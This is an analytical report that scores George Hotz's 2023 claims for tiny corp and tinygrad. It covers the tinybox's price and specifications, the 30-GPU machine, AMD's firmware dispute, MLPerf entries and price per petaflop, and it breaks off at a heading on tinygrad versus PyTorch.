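# George Hotz's compute and hardware claims at tiny corp and tinygrad, scored

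## What Hotz claimed in 2023 and how the claims are scored

George Hotz is an American programmer who became known for hacking consumer devices. In 2007, at seventeen, he became the first person reported to unlock an iPhone from its carrier, and he later broke the protection on Sony's PlayStation 3, for which Sony sued him. In 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars. He stopped running it day to day in October 2022 and founded the tiny corp a few days later. The tiny corp sells computers for AI and develops tinygrad, an open-source program for building and running neural networks. Hotz had begun tinygrad two years before founding the company.

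Hotz announced the company on 24 May 2023 in a blog post under the name geohot. He had raised $5.1 million, according to iPhone in Canada's *‘The Tiny Corp’ Launched by Original iPhone Hacker ‘Geohot’*, published the same day. His goal was "to commoditize the petaflop". He feared that a few large organisations would come to control most of the world's computing power, and he wanted fifty companies competing to sell it. For scale, he wrote that a human brain does about 20 petaflops of computation and that buying that much cost about $1 million.

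FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, roughly the number of additions and multiplications a machine can do each second. A teraflop (TFLOPS) is 10^12 operations per second and a petaflop (PFLOPS) is 10^15. Manufacturers quote a peak figure, the speed a chip could reach in theory at a stated number precision, which for AI is usually 16 bits (FP16 or BF16). Real programs run well below the peak because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data or running badly arranged code. In the founding post, Hotz wrote that an AMD card with a peak of 123 TFLOPS reached half of that on clpeak, a test program designed to do only arithmetic, and he estimated that real programs get about 25%, or some 31 TFLOPS.

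That card is a graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers designed GPUs to draw video games, but their ability to do thousands of simple sums at once also suits neural networks. Several layers of software sit between a researcher and the chip. The top layer is the framework, in which the researcher describes the network. The dominant framework is PyTorch, which began at Facebook. Below the framework, a runtime sends work to the GPU. NVIDIA's software for this is CUDA and AMD's is ROCm. The driver is the part of the operating system that controls the card, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. Firmware runs on the GPU's own control processors. AMD's firmware is closed source and signed, as the tiny corp complained in a statement that TechPowerUp carried, so outsiders can't read it properly or replace it.

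### Software first, chips last

Hotz's business argument starts from the AI chip startups. Many had taped out a chip (sent a finished design to the factory), and some of the chips worked. In his view, none of the companies had written a decent framework for its hardware, so customers were offered much worse software than NVIDIA's for about the same performance per dollar, and they kept buying NVIDIA. In *the tiny corp*, his undated pitch deck for investors, Hotz pointed to Google as the only company besides NVIDIA with a remotely successful training chip, and noted that Google had written its framework, TensorFlow, before it built the chip. One success is weak evidence that the framework should come first, particularly because Google also had plenty of money and its own data centres to fill.

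Hotz next argued that a good chip without good software was already on sale. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX cost $999 and offered 123 TFLOPS, 24 GB of memory and 960 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Hotz said it had the best FLOPS per dollar available but nobody in machine learning used it, and he blamed the software. When he put two of the cards in one machine and ran a program, the operating system crashed about half the time. His three attempts to build PyTorch for ROCm each ended in a crash or a wrong answer, while about ten builds for CUDA had worked without problems.

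In the deck he compared ten of these cards, at $9,990, with one NVIDIA A100, at $10,450 or more. The ten AMD cards had 1,230 TFLOPS to the A100's 312, and 240 GB of memory to its 40. From this he claimed that AMD was more than three times the better buy, even after the cost of the machine and three years of running it. The TFLOPS figures are peak rates, and by the deck's own numbers the A100 delivers more than twice as many TFLOPS per watt (312 on 400 watts, against 1,230 on 3,550). The ten cards also have to exchange data over a slower link. In an interview that June, Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, Hotz put the link between A100s at 600 GB/s and the ordinary PCIe connection at about 60, and granted that the difference matters for training very large models.

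So the tiny corp would write the missing software itself. Working on AMD's card, it could assume the hardware was sound and use AMD's open-source driver as a reference, whereas a startup with a new chip has to look for bugs in hardware and software at once without knowing which is at fault. The company would make money by selling computers for more than they cost to make, and Hotz thought buyers would pay extra for the machines on which tinygrad's developers had tested their work. As sales grew, it would move from consumer GPUs in a ready-made case to its own circuit boards, then chips, and eventually factories. Hotz still held to this order two and a half years later, writing in *Five years of tinygrad* that "only a fool begins by taping out a chip" (geohot, 2025).

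The founding post promised "a framework, runtime, and driver" for AMD chips. Within a month, in June, Hotz told Latent Space that he had considered writing the kernel driver but never meant to, because he had no documentation for the GPU and would have had to reverse-engineer it. The company therefore still depended on AMD for the kernel driver, which was crashing his computer.

### How tinygrad is meant to make a new chip easy

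A neural network is a long series of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. PyTorch had more than 2,000 such operators, and its developers had recently cut the essential set to 250. Running PyTorch well on a new chip requires working code for those 250 and, Hotz argued, for additional operators to make it fast. He said tinygrad had 12 operators.

Tinygrad's operations come in a few kinds. Elementwise operations, such as addition or a logarithm, work on each number separately. Reduce operations, such as a sum, shrink a tensor. Movement operations, such as reshaping, change how the program reads a tensor without copying any data. Matrix multiplication, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time, does not appear among them, because tinygrad builds it from the others. The product C of two N×N matrices A and B has entries

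C[i,j] = Σₖ A[i,k] × B[k,j]

Tinygrad reshapes A to N×1×N and the transpose of B to 1×N×N. It stretches both to N×N×N and multiplies them elementwise, which puts A[i,k] × B[k,j] at position (i,j,k). Summing over the last axis gives C.

In the founding post's example N is 2,048, so multiplying matrices this way, if done literally, would create an intermediate block of about 8.6 billion numbers. At four bytes each, that is 34 GB, more than the AMD card can store. Tinygrad avoids this through lazy evaluation. It records each operation when the programmer writes it, but does no arithmetic until something needs the result. By then it has both the multiplication and the sum, so it can fuse them into one kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU), which adds up the products as it goes and never stores the block.

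Fusion also helps with simpler expressions. Hotz told Latent Space that plain PyTorch computes A × B + C with two kernels. The first reads A and B and writes their product to memory, and the second reads the product and C and writes the sum. That makes six tensor reads and writes. A fused kernel makes four, because it reads A, B and C and writes only the answer. The arithmetic is the same, but on a GPU the reads and writes often take most of the time. Hotz acknowledged that PyTorch's developers were working on fusion too.

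All this relies on the fact that a typical neural network does the same loads, stores and arithmetic on every run, with only the numbers changing. Most programs branch on their data, so nobody can tell in advance which instructions will run or which memory they will use. Hotz estimated that the fixed pattern held for 95% of models in use, so he left data-dependent lookups out of tinygrad's basic operations. Those operations can read the third element of a tensor, but not an element whose position is given by another tensor. This lets a compiler plan everything in advance, and a future chip could omit much of the circuitry that GPUs use to make predictions and manage delays.

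In tiny corp's *tinygrad* (2023), the project's front page three days after the launch, the developers listed the operations a new accelerator must support and promised that vision and language models would then work. The chip's maker need not supply the derivatives used in training, because tinygrad works them out at a higher level. Hotz's figure of 12 operations was slightly too low. Even without the movement operations and a do-nothing operation, which he left out of his count, the page lists 13. These include exponentials, logarithms and sines, although he had described the set as additions and multiplications only. In June he said "basically 25", which is also the number on the project's current package page, tiny corp's *tinygrad*. Twenty-five is a tenth of PyTorch's reduced set of 250, and 13 is about a twentieth.

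It is much less clear whether a short list also gives speed. In May 2023 the project's developers wrote, "Now, it is slow." On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that a fast sum does not make a fast matrix multiplication, even though every matrix multiplication contains a sum, and that it is hard to compose simple operations and still get 80% of what the hardware can do. Hotz replied that at comma.ai, switching to a data normalisation method that was "pretty much the same thing" as the old one had added 70 milliseconds to each training step, because engineers had tuned the code for the old method and neglected the new one. A compiler that writes its own kernels would not depend on such tuning, and he wanted tinygrad to try many versions of each kernel and keep the fastest. The two partly agreed. The design reduces the work of getting correct answers from a new chip,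 but getting them quickly depends on the compiler, which somebody still has to make good.

### The claims and their tests

Five of Hotz's claims from the spring of 2023 are definite enough to set against a record.

| Claim | Date and wording | Made in | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tinybox | June 2023: $15,000, 738 FP16 TFLOPS, 144 GB of GPU memory | Latent Space | Buyers received that machine at that price |
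| AMD on MLPerf | 24 May 2023: "get AMD on MLPerf using the tinygrad framework" | geohot | The public results include an AMD system running tinygrad |
| Rival to PyTorch | 24 May 2023: "soon will be a serious competitor to PyTorch in many places" | geohot | Speed on the same hardware, and use outside the company |
| The 30-GPU machine | Spring 2023: 30 7900 XTX cards in "one computer", within 6 to 18 months | Hotz | The machine went on sale in that window |
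| The brain | 24 May 2023: "The human brain has about 20 PFLOPS of compute" | geohot | Independent estimates of brain computation |

MLPerf Training is a public benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, that times how long a system takes to train a set model to a set quality. Google, Intel, Huawei and Graphcore had all entered chips by 2023, and AMD, by Hotz's account, never had. An AMD entry running AMD's own software would not meet his claim, though it would show that the hardware was capable, which he already believed. He told Latent Space that he wanted the result "in a couple months, hopefully", which is too hedged to hold him to. The deck gives a firmer schedule, in which the 30-GPU machine was to reach the market together with its MLPerf results. The deck mentions LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023, so it can't be older than that. Counting from the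 May announcement, which gives Hotz the benefit of the doubt, the window runs from November 2023 to November 2024.

The PyTorch claim is the least precise of the five, because "soon", "serious" and "many places" are all open to argument. Hotz gave a baseline in June 2023, when he said tinygrad was about five times slower than PyTorch on NVIDIA cards, though twice as fast as Qualcomm's own library on the phone chip in comma.ai's devices. On its website, *tinygrad*, tiny corp sets a stricter test than Hotz did in May. It says the software will leave alpha once it can reproduce a common set of papers on one NVIDIA GPU twice as fast as PyTorch. A framework could fail that test and still be a serious competitor, so the test is useful mainly for measuring tinygrad's progress.

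*A Person of Compute* (geohot, 2023), posted a month before the launch, defined "one person of compute" as 20 PFLOPS, the combined peak of 64 A100s. The founding post then used the same number to make a claim about the brain, a claim that, unlike a definition, can be wrong.

The list of scored claims leaves out the best-known number in the founding post. Hotz wrote that if the company had even "a 3% chance of dethroning NVIDIA" it would make its owners very rich. Earlier in the post, he had mocked "foolish investors" who back chip startups because a 3% chance at a huge market seems worth the money. The sentence about NVIDIA is conditional, so he never quite said that the chance was 3%, and he gave neither a date nor a definition of "dethroning". Even if he had supplied all three, one outcome would be weak evidence about whether 3% was right. If NVIDIA kept its place, that would fit Hotz's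 forecast almost as well as a sceptic's forecast of 0.1%, since they give that outcome probabilities of 97% and 99.9%. If the tiny corp won, Hotz's forecast would look better than the sceptic's but worse than an enthusiast's 50%. Checking a 3% forecast takes a long run of similar ones, of which about 3% should come true, but this one concerns a single company.

### The grades

A claim is *delivered as stated* if the thing exists, matches the wording in every respect a buyer or user would care about, and arrived by any date Hotz gave. It is *delivered late or changed* if the company produced something that does the job described, but after the date, at a different price or to a different specification. It is *not delivered* if the company produced a substitute that does a different job, or if the date has passed and the company has produced nothing. It is *too early* to grade a claim whose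 date has not yet come. Claims without a date would never fall due, so they are graded on how things stand in December 2026. A claim is *not testable* if no evidence now available could settle it either way.

The brain figure fits this scale awkwardly because it is a factual claim, not a promise to deliver something. It can earn the top grade only if independent estimates converge near 20 PFLOPS, and it fails if they rule that number out. If the estimates vary too widely to do either, the claim is not testable.

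## The tinybox: what was announced, sold and shipped

Hotz took preorders for the tinybox from the day he announced the company, through a link in the founding post, *the tiny corp raised 5M* (geohot, 2023). A place in the queue cost $100, according to TechRadar. The specification followed in June. Six Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards would supply 738 TFLOPS and 144 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which takes about 130 GB at 16 bits per number. The machine would cost $15,000, make no more than about 50 decibels of noise and draw 1,600 watts from one ordinary 120-volt outlet.

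Hotz explained the last of those figures to Latent Space. Six cards at 350 watts each draw 2,100 watts, not counting the processor and fans. He planned to cap the cards' power, because a GPU at half its usual power still gives about 80% of its performance. With the cap, a tinybox could run from a single outlet but could not reach the full 738 TFLOPS.

### Fifteen months from preorder to sale

One of the interviewers gave the first shipping estimate, "two to six, eight months", or between August 2023 and February 2024. Hotz didn't correct him and went on to describe how hard it is to fit six GPUs into one computer. He had bought 20 extenders, which connect a GPU at a distance from the main board, and none worked at full speed.

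Early in 2024 the company had 583 preorders, parts for 12 boxes and a nearly final case, T0@st reported in *Tiny Corp. Builds AI Platform with Six AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX*. It planned to send five boxes to early buyers and then order parts for another hundred. TechRadar reported that shipping would begin in April. In March, after a dispute with AMD over firmware crashes, the company announced a second version with NVIDIA cards and let preorder holders choose between the two, TechPowerUp reported.

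On 26 August 2024 Hotz posted that 13 machines were in stock and anyone could buy one, according to Wccftech. The reporter Jowi Morales quoted a post in which the company said its factory was "at full power" and asked any preorder holder it had missed to get in touch. Open sales began 15 months after the first preorders, six months after the end of the interviewer's window and about four months after the April date. Early buyers probably got their boxes somewhat sooner.

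The red tinybox went on sale with the promised six cards, 738 TFLOPS, 144 GB and $15,000 price. The green version had six NVIDIA RTX 4090s, with a combined peak of 991 TFLOPS, and cost $25,000. Both came in a case 12 rack units (21 inches) high.

Tiny corp did not keep to the single-outlet design. According to the manual, tinygrad's *tinybox*, the machine has two 1,600-watt power supplies, too much for most household circuits, and the two plugs should go into separate circuits. An owner with only one 15-amp outlet can run a script that limits each GPU to 150 watts. That is 43% of a red card's normal draw, so the loss of speed is probably a little more than the 20% Hotz had mentioned.

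On the report's scale, this claim was *delivered late or changed*. The price, peak speed and memory were exactly as announced, which counts for a lot, but the machine missed the company's own April date and needed a second circuit. Red buyers also got software that the company rated poorly. In one post the company advised, "If you like to tinker and feel pain, buy red," and Tom's Hardware noted that the company's specifications listed the red driver as "Mediocre" and the green one as "Great".

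The company disclosed that the parts for a red box cost around $10,000. That left $5,000, a third of the price, for assembly, support and what it called a year of engineering. Hotz had told investors in the pitch deck that the company would keep between 5% and 50%, depending on the market, so a third is within that range.

### The 30-GPU machine and the later boxes

The deck had promised a much bigger computer, with thirty 7900 XTX cards, a peak of 3.69 PFLOPS and 720 GB of memory. Hotz planned to fit the cards into a case of 10 rack units, smaller than the one that eventually held six. The machine was *not delivered* by November 2024, when the window for it closed. The closest machine the company had announced that year was the tinybox pro, which had eight RTX 4090s, 1.36 PFLOPS and 192 GB. Tom's Hardware reported it as a $40,000 preorder. A customer who wanted 30 AMD cards could have networked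 five red boxes for $75,000, but Hotz had specified "one computer", and five machines on a network exchange data more slowly than cards in one case.

Hotz had also talked to Latent Space about selling training computers for $250,000 or $400,000. He said they would do 90% of most companies' training work five times faster than an NVIDIA H100 server at the same price. The boxes the company later listed were far cheaper, and most had fewer cards than the original boxes.

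The second green version, in mid-2025, had four RTX 5090s with 128 GB between them and kept the $25,000 price, according to the specification page *Tiny Corp Tinybox Green v2*. By March 2026 the company was selling a red v2 with four Radeon RX 9070 XT cards for $12,000 and another green v2 with four RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards for $65,000. The blog post *Tinybox* (z3n-iwnl.vercel.app, 2026) lists the red machine at 778 TFLOPS and 64 GB and the Blackwell one at 3,086 TFLOPS and 384 GB. According to a summary on the link-sharing site daily.dev, the company's website described the tinybox as "now shipping". In June the company posted about fitting eight of the Blackwell cards into a tinybox pro, according to backlist's *Because it's the full stack from Tensors to MMIO*, so the pro was still an active product, although a preorder and a workshop post don't show how many customers have one.

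In October 2026 the price of a box with four 9070 XTs fell to $11,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *Tinygrad refreshes Tinybox with an 'old' EPYC CPU running DDR4 RAM*, noted the older parts around the GPUs. The base build on tinygrad's shop page, *the new tinybox*, had 32 GB of system memory, while the red v2 had come with 128 GB in March. Customers add up to four GPUs, and the company builds each machine to order in one to eight weeks. The new design has one 1,700-watt power supply, so the single-plug tinybox arrived three years late, with room for four cards instead of six.

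In November the company offered a box with four refurbished MI300X chips, which AMD makes for data centres. It had 768 GB of memory and cost $60,000. It sold out in three days, and the price then rose by $29,000, as Amir reported in *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM* (2026).

### What a petaflop costs

The obvious way to test "commoditize the petaflop" is to divide a box's price by its peak speed. By that measure the first red tinybox was cheap, at about $20,300 per petaflop ($15,000 / 0.738). Hotz's figure of $1 million for 20 PFLOPS comes to $50,000 per petaflop, and the A100 in his deck cost $33,500 per petaflop without the rest of the computer.

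| Machine | GPUs | Price | Peak FP16 PFLOPS | GPU memory | Price per peak PFLOPS | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, August 2024 | 6 × RX 7900 XTX | $15,000 | 0.738 | 144 GB | $20,300 | $104 |
| Green, August 2024 | 6 × RTX 4090 | $25,000 | 0.991 | 144 GB | $25,200 | $174 |
| Pro, 2024 preorder | 8 × RTX 4090 | $40,000 | 1.36 | 192 GB | $29,400 | $208 |
| Red v2, March 2026 | 4 × RX 9070 XT | $12,000 | 0.778 | 64 GB | $15,400 | $188 |
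| Green v2, March 2026 | 4 × RTX PRO 6000 | $65,000 | 3.086 | 384 GB | $21,100 | $169 |
| New tinybox, October 2026 | 4 × RX 9070 XT | $11,000 | 0.778 | 64 GB | $14,100 | $172 |

The table leaves out the RTX 5090 box because its specification page gives only a 4-bit figure, 13.41 PFLOPS, which also assumes the chip can skip many of the numbers. According to 3DTested, the tiny corp had called 4-bit arithmetic "unusable" in January 2025, when NVIDIA used it to advertise a small AI computer.

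The lowest price per petaflop fell by 30% between June 2023 and October 2026, or about 10% a year. Most of that drop probably comes from AMD, whose newer card has a peak of about 195 TFLOPS, compared with 123 for the old one. Four of the new cards therefore have a slightly higher combined peak than six of the old ones.

Memory, by contrast, fell from 144 GB in the first red box (six 24 GB cards) to 64 GB in its successor (four 16 GB cards). The price of a gigabyte in the cheapest box rose by about 65%. A language model has to fit in GPU memory to run at full speed, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that Hotz advertised in 2023 would not fit in the 2026 red box at 16 bits. In *Tinybox*, a March 2026 Hacker News discussion, one commenter objected that a 120-billion-parameter model would fit only after heavy compression and would then run out of memory on texts of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments).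 Another replied that their own similar machine ran such a model at 30 to 50 tokens a second by keeping part of it in system memory. The refurbished MI300X box would have been the best choice for a buyer who mainly needed memory, at $78 per gigabyte before the price rise and $116 after it.

Comparing peak speeds also favors the card with the worse software. If programs reach 25% of peak, as Hotz estimated in 2023, a petaflop of useful work on the first red box cost about $81,000. The green box would have matched that if its programs reached 31%. A gap of six percentage points is easy to imagine, since the red box's driver was rated "Mediocre" and the green box's "Great", and it would erase the red box's price advantage. When Hotz called the red tinybox "the best perf/$ ML box in the world" in August 2024, he was right only for buyers whose programs ran about as efficiently on AMD as on NVIDIA.

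Hotz's definition of a commodity requires more than a low price. He said in the deck that people can specify a cryptocurrency-mining machine with two numbers, its speed per watt and its speed per dollar, and that machine learning hadn't reached that stage because "red team FLOPS" were not equal to "green team FLOPS". If they were interchangeable, they would sell for about the same price. In August 2024 the tiny corp charged 24% more for a green petaflop than for a red one, in boxes with the same amount of GPU memory. By March 2026 the difference was 37%, though some of that was for memory, since the green box then had six times as much as the red one. Petaflops have become cheaper since 2023, but judging by the company's own prices, they are not yet a commodity.

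Customers have complained about the prices throughout. CraftRigs, a hobby site, estimated in March 2026 that the parts for a red v2 would cost a private buyer about $7,000. The estimate is rough and the source is weak, but it implies a markup of about $5,000, the same as the company disclosed in 2024. Customers complained that the green version should have a better processor and more system memory for $65,000. The company had joked in its June post about ruining a $10,000 card. Four cards at that price would leave $25,000 for the rest of the machine and the profit.

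When people asked for a $3,000 machine in January 2025, the company answered, "We won't. Just buy a gaming PC." It replied to the complaints of October 2026 with "We strongly encourage others to compete with us". This fits Hotz's hope for fifty companies selling compute, and anyone can buy the same cards and install tinygrad, which is free, on them. But competing assemblers could only reduce the $5,000, because AMD and NVIDIA set the price of the chips, and the tiny corp still buys from them.

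### The exabox

The exabox, the company's largest product so far, is available only for preorder. It is a computer in a 20-foot shipping container with a peak of about one exaflop and an expected price of around $10 million, according to Phoronix's *Tiny Corp Begins Accepting Pre-Orders For Their $10M Exabox* and the summaries on daily.dev. Preorders opened in April 2026. Buyers choose AMD or NVIDIA GPUs and pay a refundable $100,000 deposit, and the company aims to ship the first units between April and September 2027, daily.dev reported.

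At those figures a petaflop would cost $10,000, half as much as in the first tinybox. The company also says the machine could complete a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations in ten weeks at 50% of its peak. The arithmetic is correct, since ten weeks is about 6 million seconds and the run would need 5 × 10^17 operations a second, or half an exaflop. But the 50% is doubtful, because it is twice what Hotz thought real programs achieved in 2023. At 25% the same run would take twenty weeks, and even that would require tinygrad to keep a whole container of GPUs busy.

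On Hacker News, one commenter asked why anyone should pay in advance for a product the company couldn't yet demonstrate. Another, who had taken preorders in 2011 for a Bitcoin hardware company that later failed, recalled that people were willing to wire $100,000 with almost no proof that the machines existed. The tiny corp has a better record, since it eventually shipped the tinybox at the promised price. But it has never shipped anything close to the size of the exabox, which costs more than 150 times as much as the $65,000 green box. The shipping date is still months away, so it is *too early* to grade.

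### Revenue and the plan to sell tokens

In December 2025 Hotz wrote that computer sales brought in about $2 million a year, which helped fund a company of six people (geohot). He didn't say how many machines were sold. If the average sale was between $15,000 and $25,000, the company sold roughly 80 to 130 boxes a year. The 583 preorders of early 2024 would have been worth $8.7 million at the red tinybox's price, more than four years of sales at that rate, so many of the people who put down $100 probably never bought a box. If the company still kept about a third of each sale, sales left it about $670,000 a year for salaries and other expenses.

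By March 2026 Hotz wanted to make money from running the computers as well. He was raising $20 million at a valuation of $200 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026). He planned to buy an $11.5 million building in Oregon with five megawatts of power, fill it with about 3,000 of AMD's next-generation graphics cards in 520 tinyboxes, and sell the output of AI models by the token through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. He expected $600,000 a month from tokens and $100,000 from renting space to comma.ai, against an electricity bill of about $50,000. He thought the building and the cards would pay for themselves in three years.

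This would be a change of direction. In the deck, he was willing to run cloud services only if customers asked for them and the company also sold the box, and the manual still includes the line "We don't have a stupid cloud service". The budget looks tight. At the target price of $2,500 each, the cards would cost $7.5 million, bringing the total with the building to $19 million. That leaves about $1,900 per box for the processor, case, memory and power supplies, compared with about $4,000 for the first red tinybox. The income forecast leaves more margin, since $650,000 a month after electricity would repay $19 million in about two and a half years if there were no other costs. TBPN Digest's account is second-hand and describes what Hotz intended in March, so it is not evidence that investors supplied the $20 million or that the company bought the building.

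## The software: AMD's drivers, MLPerf and the contest with PyTorch

The red tinybox depended on Hotz's belief that AMD made good chips and bad software, and that a few programmers could fix the software. In 2023, just two AMD cards had crashed his computer. By March 2024, hundreds of people had put down deposits for a six-card machine, and the company's training runs were still crashing.

### The firmware dispute

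The company blamed the Micro Engine Scheduler (MES), the part of an AMD GPU that assigns work to the card's computing units. According to TechPowerUp, the MES runs on firmware that AMD writes. When Hotz complained publicly, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that the "team is on it". AMD's engineers sent new firmware within a few hours, and Hotz reported that a training run had gone almost five hours without a crash, according to TechPowerUp.

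Hotz wanted to be able to fix such faults himself. When a program sends a kernel to the GPU, the driver puts it in a queue, and the firmware decides when it runs and on which units. If the card hangs, an outside developer can see that the kernel never finished, but not why. Finding the cause requires reading the firmware's code, or at least recording what the chip was doing when it stopped, and Hotz could do neither. He also could not test a fix, because AMD signs the firmware to block altered versions. He could only rearrange his own program until the crashes stopped, or report the fault to AMD and wait for a fix.

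He also wanted the scheduler for speed. Groq, a chip startup, had shown the language model Mixtral generating 500 tokens a second, and Hotz thought a tinybox could match that if his software worked closely with the scheduler. At that rate the machine has two milliseconds to run hundreds of kernels for each token, so a delay of a few microseconds before each kernel matters. Memory speed sets another limit. Mixtral uses about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, or 13 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and six 7900 XTX cards together read up to 5,760 GB a second. For a single user that allows at most about 440 tokens a second, so Hotz would also have had to compress the model below 8 bits per parameter.

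After a call with AMD, Hotz was 70% confident that AMD would agree within a week to open the firmware he needed, according to TechPowerUp's *Tiny Corp. CEO Expresses "70% Confidence" in AMD Open-Sourcing Certain GPU Firmware* (2024). He needed the scheduler and the code that manages the card's layers of memory, but AMD could keep its copy-protection code closed. He would commit to the AMD box only if AMD published a plan for opening the code he needed and the MLPerf training bug was fixed.

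AMD still hadn't agreed by 19 March, when the tiny corp paused development of the AMD box. The company now also suspected the firmware in the command processor, which reads the instructions that programs send to the card. In posts quoted in TechPowerUp's *Tiny Corp. Pauses Development of AMD Radeon GPU-based Tinybox AI Cluster* (2024), it compared AMD unfavourably with Tenstorrent, a chip startup open enough that the tiny corp felt it could fix any problem itself. It was considering Intel's cards and, "sadly", NVIDIA's. Days later Hotz revived the AMD box after finding a debugging tool, and the company later sold both AMD and NVIDIA versions.

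In early April AMD said it would publish documentation for the MES in late May and the source code later. It also opened a public page to track fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD pushes forward with its Radeon stack open-sourcing plans*. The tiny corp dismissed the news as "a red herring". It now thought the hardware scheduler was making its machines lock up, and it wanted documentation for that instead. AMD released the MES documentation in May. Harper, in *AMD responds to buggy AI software complaints*, expected the firmware to follow within weeks, but noted that the tiny corp's software was already bypassing the MES.

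The 70% forecast failed. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), with lower scores being better. Hotz gets 0.49, and a forecast of 50% would have got 0.25. One miss is weak evidence about his judgement, because three in ten forecasts made at 70% should fail. AMD promised the source code about a month after the call, so he was roughly right about its intentions, but he badly underestimated how long a large company takes to publish source code. Releasing it that summer would have made little difference to the tinybox, because the tiny corp had already worked around the MES.

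Some observers thought Hotz had brought the trouble on himself. TechPowerUp found it "peculiar" to build an AI machine from gaming cards when AMD sells a separate line, Instinct, for data centres, though it acknowledged that a startup might struggle to get them. One commenter under Harper's article complained that the tiny corp wanted data-centre support at gaming-card prices. Another, who had written firmware for a faulty chip, thought an outsider had little chance of tracking down a hardware fault even with the code, and added that AMD would first have to check the code for anyone else's intellectual property, which takes longer than a startup can wait. On this view, AMD did more for a very small customer than it had to.

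A third commenter replied that NVIDIA supports AI work on all its cards, so it was reasonable to expect the same of AMD. The green tinybox supports this, since its RTX 4090 is also a gaming card and tiny corp rated the driver "Great". Choosing gaming cards was therefore not a mistake in itself, but Hotz was wrong to assume in 2023 that AMD's open-source driver would be a good enough guide, because some of the faults were in firmware that the driver's code doesn't show. He partly conceded this in March 2024, when he wished AMD had told him "it's a consumer card, you get what you pay for".

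### A driver written in Python

Hotz had promised "a framework, runtime, and driver" for AMD chips in the founding post, and the dispute pushed the company towards writing all three. By May 2024 its runtime bypassed most of the MEC, the firmware that takes in computing jobs, as well as the MES. In December 2025 Hotz wrote that the company was starting to remove LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, after which tinygrad would need only Python to run an AMD GPU.

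In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (June 2026), where each entrant describes its own work, the tiny corp said it had run AMD's MI350 data-centre chips with its own "python-based userspace driver". A userspace driver runs as an ordinary program, outside the operating system's kernel. Programs can then send work to the GPU without going through the kernel each time, which saves a little time on every request. Python's slowness matters less here because the driver only sends commands and the GPU does the arithmetic.

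The company said its Python driver was faster than AMD's kernel driver, but didn't say by how much. Hotz still hasn't written a kernel driver, but the Python one does the same job. The company still depends on AMD's firmware, which runs on the chip's own processors.

By then AMD was paying the tiny corp to get the MI350X onto MLPerf by training Llama 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Hotz had negotiated the contract mostly in public on Twitter, where the tiny corp put its value at $2 million, about as much as a year of its computer sales. The tiny corp also said there that confidentiality was a sticking point, and the final version had no confidentiality clause.

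### AMD on MLPerf

A framework that makes calculation errors will usually fail to reach the quality that MLPerf Training requires, so an entry is good evidence that the software works from start to finish on that model.

The tiny corp first entered MLPerf in June 2024, in round v4.0. Data Phoenix named it among the newcomers and listed one AMD chip, the RX 7900 XTX, among the round's notable results. Tinygrad's tinybox manual confirms that the machines ran the company's own framework. Hotz's goal to "get AMD on MLPerf using the tinygrad framework" was *delivered as stated*. It took about a year, which is slow for what the founding post called a "short term goal", but the post set no date or speed. June 2024 also falls within the window implied by the pitch deck, although the results promised in the deck were to come from the 30-GPU machine.

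AMD made its own first entry a year later. The lists of entrants for v5.0 (MLCommons, 2025), v5.1 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 2025) and v6.0 (MLCommons) show how the two companies' records compare.

| Round | Date | Tiny corp | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0 | June 2024 | Tinyboxes running tinygrad | No entry |
| v4.1 | November 2024 | Entered | No entry |
| v5.0 | June 2025 | Entered | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B |
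| v5.1 | November 2025 | No entry | Entered |
| v6.0 | June 2026 | Training Llama 3.1 8B on MI350 chips | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and the image model FLUX.1 |

Hotz said in 2023 that AMD was missing from MLPerf because of its software, not its hardware. The v4.0 entry supports his claim, since a startup got a $999 gaming card into the results before AMD had entered anything.

AMD's software then improved substantially. AMD (2025) used ROCm and its MI300X and MI325X chips to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, an already trained model. The MI325X did about as well as NVIDIA's H200 on that task, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. A year later AMD reported a result 3.5 times faster than its first, though part of the gain came from a newer chip and lower-precision arithmetic.

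AMD also said that ten partners had entered machines with its chips, and that their results on the two Llama tests were within 6% of its own. One partner, Oracle, trained FLUX.1 on 512 MI300X chips in 64 machines. In December 2025 Hotz had written that only Google's and NVIDIA's chips had "ever been seriously used for training". Oracle's benchmark run is not the same as a company training its main model, but it got all 512 chips to work together, whereas two cards had previously crashed a single computer.

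The contract with AMD requires training Llama 3.1 405B, which is much harder than training the 8B model in the tiny corp's June 2026 entry. The 405B model has about fifty times as many parameters. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. The 8B model therefore needs about 130 GB, which fits on one MI350X with its 288 GB of memory. The 405B model needs about 6.5 TB, while a machine with eight of these chips has 2.3 TB. The tiny corp would have to split the model across several machines that exchange data throughout training, or find a way to store much less.

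NVIDIA's customers can already do this. In the same round, HPE trained the 405B model in 475 minutes on a single rack of 72 GPUs. The fastest run took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, according to NVIDIA. The tiny corp described only an 8B run, and AMD's own entries covered three other tests (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*). By June 2026, the tiny corp had put the MI350 on MLPerf but had not shown the result that AMD had contracted for. The next round, v6.1, followed on 16 November. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, reports that the company's platform was again the only one with results on every test.

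### Tinygrad against PyTorch

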